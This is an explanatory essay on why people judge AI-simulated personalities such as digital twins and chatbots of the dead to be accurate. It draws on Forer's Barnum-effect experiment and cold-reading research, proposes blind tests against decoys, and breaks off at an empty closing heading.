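# Why people judge simulated personalities to be accurate, and how to test that judgment

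## What it means for a simulated personality to be accurate

A simulated personality is a computer system that speaks or answers as a particular person would. Researchers and companies also call it a persona, a digital twin or a clone, and the person it imitates is its target. Most run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write by predicting how a text is likely to continue. The usual evidence that an imitation is good is that someone has tried it and recognised the target. That recognition may be mistaken. In a 1948 classroom experiment, Bertram Forer showed that people will accept a general character sketch as a description of themselves in particular, and clients of spirit mediums have long recognised dead relatives in statements that would fit many families.

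Simulated personalities are sometimes used to stand in for survey respondents. A research firm asks each member of a panel a long list of questions, gives each member's answers to a language model, and then sends new questions to the model instead of the person. In the Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) found that these simulated respondents, or digital twins, estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

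Other simulations write as their owners. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the digital-currency company Circle, gave an AI agent his podcast interviews, published writing and internal messages, at first to get help with drafts. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), Allaire was so impressed by how well it captured his thinking that he opened it to his more than 1,000 employees, who can test ideas on it before bringing them to him. Here the judge, meaning whoever rates or identifies the output, was the target himself.

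Some chatbots simulate people who have died. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked 16 bereaved people to briefly describe their relationship with someone they had lost, and that person's personality and way of talking. A researcher gave each description to OpenAI's GPT-4 and relayed messages between it and the participant. In one version of the chat, the model wrote as the dead person, and one man said "it felt like I was actually talking with my grandpa".

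Anyone who offers a simulated personality claims more for it than the maker of an ordinary chatbot does. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) distinguishes generic agents, which represent nobody in particular, from persona agents, which represent a type of person, and digital twins, which represent an individual. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes personalized agents, which are tools adapted to their user, from personal agents, which replicate the user's voice and reasoning. For example, an assistant that has learned to book aisle seats for its user is personalized, but nobody expects it to talk like that user.

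### How builders make them

A general-purpose model has little or no information about most private individuals, so the builder has to supply it. The simplest way is to put it in the prompt, the text given to a model before it replies. A prompt can contain a few lines of description, as in Manning and colleagues' study, or the whole transcript of a two-hour interview.

Retrieval suits archives that are too large to fit in a prompt. Wellyanto and colleagues built an imitation of their paper's lead author from 434,085 messages he had sent or received over about a decade. Their software cut the archive into passages of 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For each new chat message, it looked up the 50 passages closest in meaning and added them to the prompt, along with a personality profile, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. These passages made up about 25,000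 of the prompt's 31,000 tokens.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on the target's own messages, so its phrasing becomes more like the target's. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on ten years of a volunteer's private messages and compared the result with retrieval and with combinations of the two. Fine-tuning helped mainly with everyday chat, where brevity and tone matter most, while retrieval helped more with questions about opinions and preferences. When the researchers asked what films or shows the volunteer liked, the fine-tuned model gave a short, casual answer: mysteries and science fiction. The retrieval system offered action, fantasy and *The Lord of the Rings* in a less individual voice, and a combined system offered science fiction such as *Interstellar*. The casual tone of the first answer doesn't show which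 of the three describes the volunteer's taste correctly.

### What "just like her" can mean

In an invented case, Irene, a retired school cook from Swansea, has died, and her grandson asks a chatbot built from her text messages whether he should accept a job in Toronto. It replies, "Take it, cariad. I left Swansea at nineteen with one suitcase and never looked back. Tara x".

The reply matches Irene's style, since she called everyone cariad, wrote in short sentences and signed off in the same way. The biographical facts are wrong, because she left at twenty-six, with a husband, and moved back two years later. The opinion is also wrong. Irene thought that families should live near each other, and she said so at every wedding. The reply is brisk and warm, as Irene was, so it matches her traits, the lasting dispositions that psychologists measure with questionnaires. Behaviour is what a person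 does in a given situation, and the chatbot gets Irene's wrong, because she never gave her grandchildren advice but asked them what their mother thought.

The grandson may well feel that he has heard from her, because the style is right in every line. To notice the errors, he would have to remember some dates and doubt an answer he was probably hoping for.

People also weigh these things unevenly when they judge. Wellyanto and colleagues had groups of three friends play a game in which one player texts with the other two and has to work out which is a named friend and which is an impostor. Afterwards, most groups mentioned word choice, spelling and emoji habits, and signs of diligence or sociability, but few mentioned values and preferences. This is partly because the topics, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, gave players little chance to express opinions. But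 even in Manning and colleagues' study, where people could talk about whatever they liked, one man recalled thinking "okay, that's not him anymore" when a chatbot that had his stepfather's background right used a greeting his stepfather would never have used.

Systems also simulate some aspects of a person better than others. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for persona simulation, splits the task into six abilities: consistency of opinion, recall of the person's past, reasoning, word choice, tone and sentence structure. Models did best on word choice and opinion, and recall was among their weaknesses. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found that richer personal profiles improved the content of a twin's text but did not bring its style closer to the individual's. A twin's conduct is a separate matter. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for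 You?* (2026) starts from the premise that a twin can hold a conversation on its owner's behalf, and examines what it would need to judge the people it meets as the owner would.

A simulated personality should be called accurate only in the respects that somebody has observed. Henrickson (2023) reports in *Chatting with the dead* that a chatbot a man trained on his dead fiancée's old messages appeared to mimic her writing style accurately. This doesn't show whether the chatbot could accurately represent her views on a question she never wrote about.

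### Fidelity and plausibility

Fidelity is the degree to which a simulation matches its target and not just people in general. Plausibility is the degree to which its output seems like something a person like the target might say, whether or not the target would. The reply from Irene's chatbot is very plausible, because many Welsh grandmothers could have written it.

Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, a conceptual paper on AI personality clones, separates three criteria that the word "identity" can cover. Fidelity to a target is whether a system behaves like a particular person rather than someone else. Generic human-likeness is whether it can pass for human, which is what a Turing test measures. Individuality is whether it has a trajectory of its own, with something at stake and consequences that nobody can cancel. Brunet argues that these are logically independent. A chatbot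 playing a fictional character can pass for human without resembling any real person, and a system can match a person's questionnaire answers without being an individual. A survey stand-in needs fidelity but not individuality, and evidence of human-likeness cannot establish that it has fidelity.

Brunet also scores indistinguishability. A judge sees two outputs and has to say which came from the real person and which from the clone. If the judge is right in a share *a* of the trials, the judge's advantage is |2*a* − 1|, and the clone's score is 1 minus that advantage. A judge who performs at chance (*a* = 0.5) gives the clone a perfect score of 1. A judge who is right 75% of the time gives it 0.5, and so does one who is right 25% of the time, because a judge who mistakes the clone for the person more often than chance is still telling the two apart.

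The score depends on the judge and the procedure as well as the system, and a different judge can change it completely. Guo and colleagues showed strangers a basic profile of their volunteer and asked them to rank replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. The strangers ranked some of the simulated replies above the real ones, while the volunteer's friends ranked the real ones first. The strangers could judge only by what a person with that profile might plausibly write, and the volunteer's real replies did not stand out by that standard.

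Simulated survey answers can also match the totals while getting individuals wrong. If one person answers yes to a question and another answers no, while their simulations answer no and yes, the total is exactly right but both simulations are wrong. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) recounts that the first language-model simulators of survey respondents aimed only to match the spread of opinion within social groups, and that researchers turned to identifiable individuals later. It adds that rich personal data has produced plausible totals more easily than real differences between people. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the issue for anyone who wants to use the output as research data is whether the answers carry enough information, however human they look.

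Researchers measured believability before they measured fidelity. The best-known early study, *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), filled a small game town with 25 characters run by a language model. Each character began as one paragraph of description. Software kept a written record of what happened to the character, drew broader conclusions from the record and made daily plans. After two days of game time, the researchers interviewed the characters, asking questions such as who was running for mayor or what they would do if their breakfast was burning. One hundred evaluators each watched a replay of one character's life and ranked five sets of answers from most to least believable. The full system came first, with a rating of 29.89 on a scale borrowed from video-game rankings. Two versions with parts of the memory switched off came second and third. Answers that human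 crowdworkers had written in character came fourth, at 22.95. A version with no memory came last, though not significantly below the crowdworkers' answers.

This was a sensible thing to measure for invented characters. Park and colleagues took the idea from work on game characters and animated film, where the aim is an illusion of life. There was no real villager whose answers could have proved the system wrong, so the evaluators could check an answer only against the character's record. Even so, the study found a kind of error that matters a good deal when the target is a real person. One character described her neighbour, Adam Smith, as the economist who wrote *Wealth of Nations*, because the model had filled a gap about the neighbour with general knowledge about his more famous namesake.

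The same lead author later built agents from interviews with 1,052 real people. Because these agents represented real people, an answer could be believable and still be wrong about the person. Some research deliberately leaves accuracy aside. *Remember You* (2026), a study of how mourners use chatbots of the dead, states that it is not concerned with whether AI can perfectly replicate the deceased.

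### Where the comparison with mediums holds

Mediums claim to pass on messages from the dead. Researchers call the client the sitter and the statements the client receives the reading. A sitter is much like someone trying out a chatbot of a grandmother, because both are rating output about a person they care about and would like it to fit. That wish can be strong. One woman in Manning and colleagues' study, whose grandmother had once promised to visit her after death, thanked the chatbot for keeping the promise. Another participant was struck by the line "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered how the bot had come up with it. The question would suit almost anyone who looks after other people. When an AI version of a parent produced the remark "It's hard to unlearn things that kept you alive", a writer in Scientific American concluded, "This does sound like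 my father." The remark may have sounded like him, but it would also sound like many other fathers who had been through hard times.

Nor does one have to be bereaved to want a good fit. Allaire was judging a likeness of himself that he had made.

The comparison with a medium fails because a simulation's information has a known source. A medium claims to have no ordinary source, so a specific and correct statement about the dead person needs an explanation, whether luck, fraud or something paranormal. The builder of a simulation supplies the data openly. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) lists social media posts, emails, text messages, photos, videos and voice recordings among the usual materials. If Irene's chatbot mentions Swansea, that is unsurprising, because Swansea is in her messages. In Manning and colleagues' study, the participants had supplied the descriptions themselves, so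 part of what they recognised may have been their own account.

*Immediate and accessible grief treatment via cold reading chatbots*, a University of Salford project, proposes a chatbot that imitates a psychic medium, for mourners whose relatives left too few messages to build a simulation from. The chatbot needs no data about the dead person because it relies on cold reading, the technique of making a stranger feel known through general statements, visible cues and the stranger's own reactions. If such a chatbot can console mourners, then the fact that a chatbot with a full archive consoles them does not show that it is drawing on the archive.

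To assess a simulation, then, we need to find out whether it uses the data that its builder supplied. A system can have ten years of Irene's messages and still answer as any woman of her age from her town might. But it can also use the messages well, and a user who is impressed by it may be right, since an accurate simulation, unlike a message from the dead, requires nothing supernatural. One way to test this is to show a judge the output alongside a decoy, which is output made for a different target, and have the judge pick the real target's output without knowing which is which. Investigators have tested mediums in the same way, by mixing a sitter's own reading with readings meant for other people.

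## Why people accept general descriptions as accurate

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Forer describes meeting a night-club graphologist, who read character from handwriting. The graphologist argued that the method was scientific because clients confirmed the readings. Forer replied that a psychologist could give a reading blindfolded and get just as much confirmation, and he then showed this with his own students.

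### Forer's experiment

Forer told the 39 students in his introductory psychology class about his Diagnostic Interest Blank, a questionnaire about the hobbies, reading, job duties and secret hopes of one's ideal person. They asked to take it and have their personalities evaluated. A week after they filled it in, Forer gave each of them a typed sketch with the student's name at the top. A quiz was due that day, so he could seat the students two places apart without making them suspicious. All 39 sketches consisted of the same 13 statements, most of which he had taken from an astrology book sold at a news-stand.

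The students rated, from 0 to 5, how well the questionnaire revealed personality and how well the sketch revealed the basic characteristics of their own personality. Then they marked each statement in the sketch true, false or uncertain.

| Rating | Students who gave it to the sketch | Students who gave it to the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 18 | 25 |
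| 5 | 16 | 13 |

Both averages are 4.3. Students were less positive about individual statements, accepting 10.2 of the 13 on average, and only two students accepted them all. Sixteen students had given the sketch a perfect 5, so at least 14 of them then marked some part of it false or uncertain. The most critical student accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. Across the class, students who accepted more statements tended to rate the sketch higher, but the number they accepted had no significant relation to their ratings of the questionnaire.

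Forer concluded that judging a description as a whole is more likely to mislead than judging each statement in it. The same risk arises when someone sums up an hour with a chatbot as "just like her", because the summary leaves out the replies that were unlike her.

Forer also found that people remember having been less impressed than they were. Three weeks after revealing the trick, he asked the 32 students present to write down their ratings from memory. Half of the 16 who had given the sketch a 5 remembered a lower number, and nobody remembered a higher one. Forer thought they were protecting their self-esteem. Studies of how convincing a simulation is should therefore collect ratings when people first judge it.

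Students still show the Barnum effect. Gonthier and Thomassin (2024), in *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect*, gave a fake online personality test to 2,269 psychology undergraduates in five cohorts, just before their first course on psychological measurement. Eighty-five percent rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it as future psychologists. According to The Ghana Report's *Why You Might Not Want to Trust a Personality Test*, the students had answered 30 items such as "I tend to procrastinate" and rated 20 "life dreams", including winning the lottery and living forever. Their average rating was 3.59 on a scale from 0 to 5, which is lower than the 4.3 that Forer's students gave his questionnaire but still high for a fake test.

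### Why agreement cannot validate the test

Forer called the practice of checking a description by asking the person it describes "personal validation". His objection starts from the fact that a statement true of nearly everyone does not distinguish one person from another, just as having two eyes does not distinguish one vertebrate from another. Almost everyone has almost every psychological trait to some degree, and people differ in how strong each trait is, so a description that leaves out the degree fits people in general.

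People have trouble noticing that a general description of them also fits others. They know their own doubts directly but see much less of other people's, so a common trait can feel unique to them. Forer compared this to students who recognise their own problems in textbooks of abnormal psychology.

A client who accepts some of the statements then approves the whole sketch, the test behind it and perhaps the theory behind the test, without having examined them. These conclusions don't follow, since two contradictory theories can lead to the same prediction. In Forer's class, the sketch was not based on the students' answers, so their agreement with it was no evidence for the questionnaire. Forer held that validation requires a variety of confirmed predictions that differ from one client to the next.

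When the target of a simulation reads a few sentences and says "that's me", they may likewise credit the archive of messages and the method that the builder used. Forer's argument implies that the target's agreement is poor evidence about the archive or the method, though either could still be useful.

### What makes a statement fit

Psychologists later named the acceptance of such sketches the Barnum effect. Dickson and Kelly's (1985) research review, *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, traces the name to P. T. Barnum, the circus owner whose formula was to have a little something for everybody. A Barnum statement sounds personal but fits most people. Forer's sketch contains several kinds of Barnum statement.

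Of the 39 students, 38 rated "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" as true, and the other was uncertain. Because the statement includes no frequency or degree, it fits both someone who regrets one remark a month and someone who lies awake every night going over the day. If Forer had written "you are more critical of yourself than nine in ten of your classmates", most of the class would have had good reason to reject it.

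Thirty-four students agreed that they were at times "extroverted, affable, sociable" and at other times "introverted, wary, reserved". Reviewers call a statement like this double-headed. It covers both ends of a scale, so it can be wrong only about someone who behaves the same way with everyone.

According to another statement, the reader at times has serious doubts about having made the right decision. Again, 38 students accepted it. Most adults have doubted a decision, and readers think of a particular one of their own. If a student is wondering whether to leave a girlfriend or give up chemistry, the sentence seems to be about the girlfriend or the chemistry, although the writer knew of neither. One of the proposed explanations Dickson and Kelly list for the effect is that loose wording lets people project their own interpretations onto a text.

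Thirty-five students accepted the description "disciplined and self-controlled outside" but "worrisome and insecure inside" as accurate. An observer could not easily refute it, because a person who fits it would appear calm. It also feels distinctive, because readers know their own worries but see mainly other people's composure.

Flattery also helped people accept the description. Thirty-four students agreed that they were proud of thinking independently and did not accept what others said "without satisfactory proof". A student who disagreed would have had to admit to being gullible.

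Vague wording alone was not enough to make students accept a statement. "Some of your aspirations tend to be pretty unrealistic" is as vague as any other statement in the sketch, but only 12 students accepted it, while nine rejected it and 18 were uncertain. It is also one of the least flattering of the 13 statements.

Dickson and Kelly mention another type of statement, one that is typical of the reader's group, such as "you find that study is not always easy" for students. A builder who knows only that the target was a Welsh grandmother can write many such lines. They also work in the first person. For example, when the chatbot that imitates Irene, the retired school cook, writes "I worried about you more than I ever let on", it repeats Forer's claim about outward calm and inward worry in a grandmother's voice.

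### What raises acceptance

Most experiments since Forer's have followed his design. People take a test, wait for it to be scored, receive a sketch that is usually the same for everyone, and rate its accuracy. Researchers have varied one feature at a time and found which ones affect the ratings. Most participants in the studies that Dickson and Kelly reviewed were university students, so the results may not apply as well to other people.

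People rate a personality description as more accurate when they believe it was written for them. Snyder and Larson (1972) told some participants that their sketch was specifically for them and others that it was generally true of people. The first group rated the sketch as more accurate. Several later experiments repeated the result. Two others found no significant difference, although their results mostly leaned the same way. Anyone who tries a simulation of a named person is in the same position as the first group, because they know from the start that it is meant to represent a specific person.

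Favourable content has a similar effect. In all but one of the studies that compared them, people accepted flattering sketches more readily than unflattering ones. In the exception, judges scored the participants' comments. When later researchers repeated that study but let participants rate the sketches themselves, they found the usual preference. The reason for this preference is less certain. Turning a pleasant statement into an unpleasant one usually also changes its base rate, the share of people for whom it is true. More people are kind to their friends than cheat them, so a reader who accepts the first description and rejects the second may be judging both correctly.

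The status of the person who delivers the sketch matters less than one might expect. Ulrich and colleagues (1963) had students test a friend and then give the friend a stock description. The friends knew that the students were beginners, but gave the descriptions an average rating of 4.05, close to the 4.38 that people had given when a psychologist delivered the sketch. People accepted computer printouts about as readily as handwritten sketches. Dickson and Kelly found that status clearly mattered only for unfavourable descriptions, which people accept more readily from someone of high status.

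Findings on the type of test are mixed. Snyder (1974) found that people rated the same sketch at 4.54 when they thought it came from a projective test (interpreting ambiguous material such as inkblots), 4.36 when they thought it came from an interview, and 4.22 when they thought it came from an objective test. Other researchers found no significant difference. In one experiment, people rated a sketch from a satirical test at 3.84 and a sketch from a valid one at 4.06, but with 13 and 16 people in the two groups, the experiment was unlikely to detect a modest effect. Dickson and Kelly found a weak trend in favour of projective tests.

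It is also unclear how much prior faith in tests contributes. In *Cognitive Mechanisms of the Barnum Effect in Personality Tests*, Gao and Qi (2025) gave 79 Chinese university students the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types, and then gave them all the same text as their result. The text described them as, among other things, very considerate but sometimes aware of selfish aspects in themselves. The students rated its accuracy at 7.46 out of 10 on average, and those who believed more strongly in personality tests rated it much higher (a correlation of 0.78, where 1 is the maximum). But they reported their belief after reading the text, so being impressed by it may have strengthened that belief. Hinrichsen and Bradley (1974), whose work Dickson and Kelly describe, asked people for their opinion of tests beforehand and found no significant difference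 in accuracy ratings between those with low and high opinions.

Reading a personality description can also change how people describe themselves. Delaney and Woodyard (1974) gave people astrological profiles that described them as either high or low in dominance and liking for change. On a personality questionnaire afterwards, those given the "high" profiles rated themselves higher on these traits. A target should therefore fill in the questionnaire used to check her digital twin before she chats with it. Otherwise, the twin may match her answers partly because the chat changed how she describes herself.

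### Predictions and profiles credited to AI

Lee's MIT master's thesis, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), applied Forer's method to predictions that supposedly came from an AI system. The 238 participants gave their date, hour and place of birth, took a short personality test and played an investment game. In the game they divided $10,000 of virtual money among high-, medium- and low-risk investments over ten rounds. Lee told them they would receive personal predictions about their future investment behaviour from astrology, from personality analysis and from AI.

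In fact Lee and her collaborators had written the predictions in advance, with ChatGPT producing some variations. Half of the participants, chosen at random, read that they were likely to invest rationally and earn above-average returns, while the rest read that they were impulsive and would earn less than average. Each participant saw three versions of the same prediction, which differed mainly in their openings. One mentioned the Moon and Saturn, another the participant's Myers-Briggs profile, and the third an AI that interprets "clicks, likes, and digital whispers". Participants then rated each version from 1 to 7 for validity, personalisation, reliability and usefulness.

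Averaged over the three sources, the favourable predictions scored 4.89 for validity and 5.18 for personalisation. The unfavourable ones scored 3.70 on both, a little below the middle of the scale. The gaps for reliability (4.07 against 3.32) and usefulness (4.34 against 3.61) were smaller. Neither text drew on anything the participant had done, so the favourable one seemed more personal because of how it described them. Lee assigned the texts at random, so the gaps did not arise because better investors received more favourable predictions. But more people may be sensible investors than rash ones, or may at least think they are, so the study does not show whether people rated the favourable text higher because they enjoyed the praise or because it matched their opinion of themselves.

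The label made some difference. In Lee's statistical model, participants who read the favourable text rated the astrological version 0.66 points less valid than the AI version, and the personality version about as valid as the AI one. People who believed the predictions from astrology and personality also tended to believe the AI prediction. This is partly expected, because all three predicted the same thing in nearly the same words. More surprisingly, people who did well on puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and who said they enjoyed hard thinking, were not significantly more sceptical of the AI prediction. Familiarity with AI, astrology or personality psychology made no significant difference either. Participants who were more interested in their own future investment behaviour rated the predictions more valid.

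Lee's participants rated a text that used no information about them. Newer systems do use such information, which makes people's ratings harder to interpret. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 people hold 20 short conversations with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, from which a language model estimated their scores on five broad personality traits. The participants also took a standard 50-item questionnaire on the same traits. The two sets of scores agreed only moderately, with correlations from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion, but participants rated the accuracy of both at about 4 out of 5. The two methods gave significantly different scores for agreeableness, yet the participants' accuracy ratings did not differ significantly. People who found one method accurate also tended to find the other accurate, so part of each rating probably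 reflects how generous the rater is. The study was small, and the questionnaire is an imperfect standard because it relies on self-report. The participants were also judging numbers, and few people could say whether their agreeableness score should be 62 or 74.

Written profiles can make bolder claims. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), participants read profiles of themselves that an AI system had inferred and supported with examples. One participant said that "its assessment of my personality is better than my own", at least in a professional setting, and noted that the system had correctly detected a tendency to run meetings even when someone else was leading them. Many people never do that, so the match is more informative than any in Forer's sketch. The researchers also had participants compare responses blind, so they did not rely on such praise.

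There is evidence that people notice real personalisation. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied people who repeatedly asked an AI model for relationship advice, and compared an ordinary model with versions that drew on memory or on a survey. Participants rated both of these versions as clearly more personalised than the ordinary one, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random user of a personalised version would give a higher rating than a random user of the ordinary one about seven times in ten. Ratings from many people, with a control group, can therefore show that a system is using information about its users, but one delighted user's rating cannot, because the comparison would go the other way about three times in ten.

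### If the statements are true, where is the mistake?

Forer's subtitle calls his experiment a demonstration of gullibility, but Dickson and Kelly object to seeing the people in such studies that way. They think people accept many Barnum statements because the statements fit and because people have nothing else to compare them with. The same people would probably not accept that they have one brown eye and one grey. A student who agreed that she tended to criticise herself was probably right, so it would be odd to call her gullible.

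This is a good defence of the students' marks for single statements, but not of their ratings of the questionnaire. Of the 39 students, 38 rated the questionnaire 4 or 5 based on a sketch that did not depend on their answers. They were entitled to say that the sketch was largely true of them, but not that the questionnaire had revealed this.

Agreement with a description is evidence that the describer knows the person only if the person would be less likely to agree with a describer who didn't know them. Forer described 39 students as self-critical without using anything he knew about them, and 38 agreed. Knowing them well could have added at most one more agreement, so their agreement was little evidence that he knew them.

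People can often recognize that a general description also fits others when they are asked about it directly. Greene (1977), whose study Dickson and Kelly review, asked students whether a general sketch was accurate and, separately, whether it described them as unique individuals. The students said it was accurate but could describe their classmates equally well. When researchers instead asked participants to rate how well a sketch described themselves and people in general, participants usually rated it truer of themselves. They could not all have been right, because they had all read much the same sketch. Dickson and Kelly suspect that people separate accuracy from uniqueness mainly when the question prompts them to.

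Harris and Greene (1984) gave students three kinds of feedback: Barnum statements, their real results from an established personality inventory, and the reverse of those results. The students rated the Barnum statements as more accurate than their real results, but less individual. If the same holds for simulations, an evaluator who asks only "How accurate is this?" may prefer a bland imitation to one that captures the person but gets a few things wrong.

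A general statement can still be based on knowledge of the person. A chatbot could have learned from Irene's messages that she worried more than she let on, and her grandson would then be right to agree. But he would also have agreed if the builder had loaded another grandmother's messages by mistake.

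## How conversation creates an impression of accuracy

Forer's students read a finished sketch, but a fortune-teller talking with a client can adapt each statement to the client's response to the last one, and so can a chatbot. The description may end up specific and correct because the client supplied the details.

### How a cold reading works

Ray Hyman, a psychologist who had read palms for extra money when he was young, gave the standard account of the technique in *Cold Reading* (1977). He describes a reader who begins by guessing from the client's clothes, jewellery, hands, posture and speech. His example is a story by the magician John Mulholland about a woman of about thirty who visited a reader in the 1930s. She wore expensive jewellery, a wedding ring, a cheap black dress and shoes of a type then sold for people with foot trouble. The reader guessed that she was a recent widow,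 short of money, with a new job that kept her on her feet. The reader also guessed that another man had proposed and that she felt guilty about marrying so soon. Mulholland says all of this was right, but a story about wrong guesses would have been less likely to be retold.

Most readings need less deduction, because most clients come about love, money or health. Suppose a reader tells a woman in her fifties that she is worried about someone younger. Her face changes, so the reader asks, "A son or a daughter?" She answers that her son has hardly phoned since he married. The reader talks about other things for a few minutes, then says that a young man in the family has drawn away and that a woman has come between them. The client later tells a friend that the reader knew all about her son and his wife.

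Hyman calls the question about a son or daughter "fishing". If the client says yes, the reader turns the question into a statement, and if she says no, the reader has claimed nothing. Palmists can fish by saying that time is short and asking whether to start with the line for love, work, personal problems or health, because the client's choice shows what is on her mind.

Clients can forget how much they contributed to a reading. Hyman once watched a tea-leaf reading in which the client talked for three-quarters of the time. Afterwards, the client insisted that she hadn't said a word and praised the reader for telling her things that she had told the reader. *Cold Reading*, an article in the Society for Psychical Research's online Psi Encyclopedia, observes that clients often remember the conclusion of a reading but forget how it was reached. In one example, a psychic on Canadian television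 told the host that she saw the month of January and something strong about a person connected with it. The host later credited her with knowing that his birthday was in January, but she had not mentioned a birthday.

These are single cases, and the Psi Encyclopedia article also notes little evidence that clients generally remember a reader's hits better than the misses. Someone evaluating a chatbot need not rely on memory, because the transcript shows who mentioned what first.

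### The reversed palm readings

In *How Not to Test Mediums* (2003), Hyman recalls that he did not believe in palmistry when he took it up as a teenager, but his clients' praise converted him within months. Some phoned to report that his predictions had come true. While Hyman was a student, the stage mind-reader Stanley Jaks suggested that he tell a client the opposite of what her hand indicated. She said it was the most accurate reading she had ever had. He tried it on several more people, with the same success, and changed his degree from journalism to psychology to find out why.

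Hyman (2012) explains in *Manual for Cold Reading Workshop* that his palm readings included concrete claims from palmistry books as well as vague remarks. According to these books, for example, a break one-third of the way along the head line meant a serious condition of the head or brain at about the age of thirty. Hyman was surprised by how often clients confirmed such statements.

The story is an anecdote about a few clients, and Hyman knew which readings he had reversed. He could still watch the clients' faces and adjust what he said. The reversal suggests that the lines on the hand contributed nothing to his success, but it doesn't show how much of that success came from general wording, his confident manner or the clients' reactions. Someone could try the same experiment on a simulated personality by loading the wrong person's messages and seeing whether the user is any less impressed.

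### What the sitter supplies

*A Critique of Schwartz et al.'s After-Death Communication Studies* (Wiseman and O'Keeffe, 2001) quotes an exchange from an experiment in which a sitter could answer a medium only with yes or no. The medium said that the sitter's father was speaking about "the loss of child" and asked whether that made sense. She said yes. The medium asked whether it had happened twice, because her father said twice, and she said yes again. The medium then said that her father was now saying three times, and she replied, "That's correct."

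She first contributes by interpreting the medium's statement. The medium has not said whose child it was, when the loss happened, or whether the child died at birth or at age forty. She has to choose a meaning that fits her family before she can agree.

She needs a second loss to agree to "twice", so the question prompts her to look for one. She might think of a miscarriage or the loss of a brother's baby. This is selective recall, because she looks for events that fit and not for reasons to say no.

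By the third turn she has already accepted the father's message and his first count. She now accepts a new number without objecting that the old one must have been wrong.

The transcript doesn't show what she was thinking. One innocent explanation is that a woman who has lost three children has also lost two. If so, the message "twice" was a mistake, and she didn't correct it. Anyone who counted her answers would record three correct statements, even though the medium changed the number during the conversation.

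Even a one-word answer gives the medium information. Wiseman and O'Keeffe point out that a tearful yes to a question about a dead man suggests a father or son, while a flat one suggests a distant uncle. A yes also doesn't guarantee that the medium's statement is true. Hyman describes a sitter who kept going along with a medium's belief that her husband was dead, although he was sitting in the next room.

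### The same sequence in a chat

In his 1977 article, Hyman called the computer program Doctor "a primitive cold reader". The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote Doctor to imitate a psychotherapist. It picked out keywords from what people typed and turned their statements into questions. When a young woman wrote that her boyfriend had made her come there, Doctor asked whether he had. Many exchanges later, when she had moved on to her father and to bullies, it asked whether this had anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. Doctor understood nothing, but many users refused to believe that a program was writing the replies.

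People can also feel understood when the replies they get are unrelated to what they said. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel had people describe a serious personal problem to a counsellor in the next room and then ask yes-or-no questions about it. The counsellor's answers came from a table of random numbers. According to Hyman, the typical participant was sure that the counsellor had understood the problem and given sound advice.

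A language model is much better than Doctor at repeating back what the user tells it. The user's earlier messages normally stay in the text it uses to write each reply, so it can reword a fact from the second message and repeat it in the twentieth. In an invented chat, Irene's chatbot tells her grandson that it has been thinking about their summers by the sea. He replies that he misses the caravan at Tenby, and Grandad burning the sausages. "That caravan!" it answers. "And your grandad and his burnt sausages, cariad." It adds that Irene's sister used to come too, and that he learned to swim there.

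He corrects the chatbot, saying that Auntie Bethan hated camping and that he learned to swim at the baths in Swansea. "Of course," it replies. "Bethan wouldn't set foot in a caravan. And it was the baths, wasn't it?" Then it mentions the Welsh cakes that Irene kept in a biscuit tin under the bunk. He had forgotten the tin and is delighted.

The chatbot uses the details of his memories and accepts his corrections because friendly replies do that, not because anyone set out to deceive him. By the end, it has described the holidays almost as he remembers them, and he may not notice that half of the description came from him.

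Reminding people that they are talking to a machine might not weaken the impression of accuracy. 18Forty's *AI Knows You Better Than You Think. That's a Problem* cites experiments by the psychologist Gustav Kuhn in which many people believed a fake psychic's performance was real, even though they had been told beforehand that it was a magic act.

### Where chatbots differ from psychics

Bjarnason (2023), in *The LLMentalist Effect*, argues that chatbots reproduce a psychic's technique by accident. He writes that both audiences select themselves, since sceptics tend to stay away. Publicity prepares the believers, and warnings about "hallucinations" excuse mistakes in advance, much as psychics blame a weak connection to the spirit world. Users who keep talking then feel that the replies are specifically about them, although Bjarnason considers the replies "statistically generic".

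Bjarnason partly blames training with human feedback. Companies pay people to rank a model's replies, then train the model to produce the kind that rank highly. He reasons that low-paid raters seldom have time to check facts, so they reward a confident tone, which trains the model to write like a psychic. He thinks the developers did not intend this and have fooled themselves, as Hyman did with palmistry.

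Bjarnason's account of how users convince themselves is plausible, but he did not measure how often chatbots make such statements or whether training with human feedback makes them more common. He is also wrong that the replies are merely generic. A cold reader has to get the particulars from the client, but a model has learned from an enormous amount of text and may have been given the target's own messages. Bjarnason also called the reasoning of language models an illusion, but they have since solved hard problems whose answers a computer can check, and a user's wish to believe cannot make a wrong answer pass.

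The chatbot simulating Irene may have found the biscuit tin in a text message from 2019. Her grandson told it about the burnt sausages a minute earlier. Both details make him feel he is talking to someone who was there, but only the tin is evidence that the chatbot has learned something about Irene.

### AI fortune-telling in China

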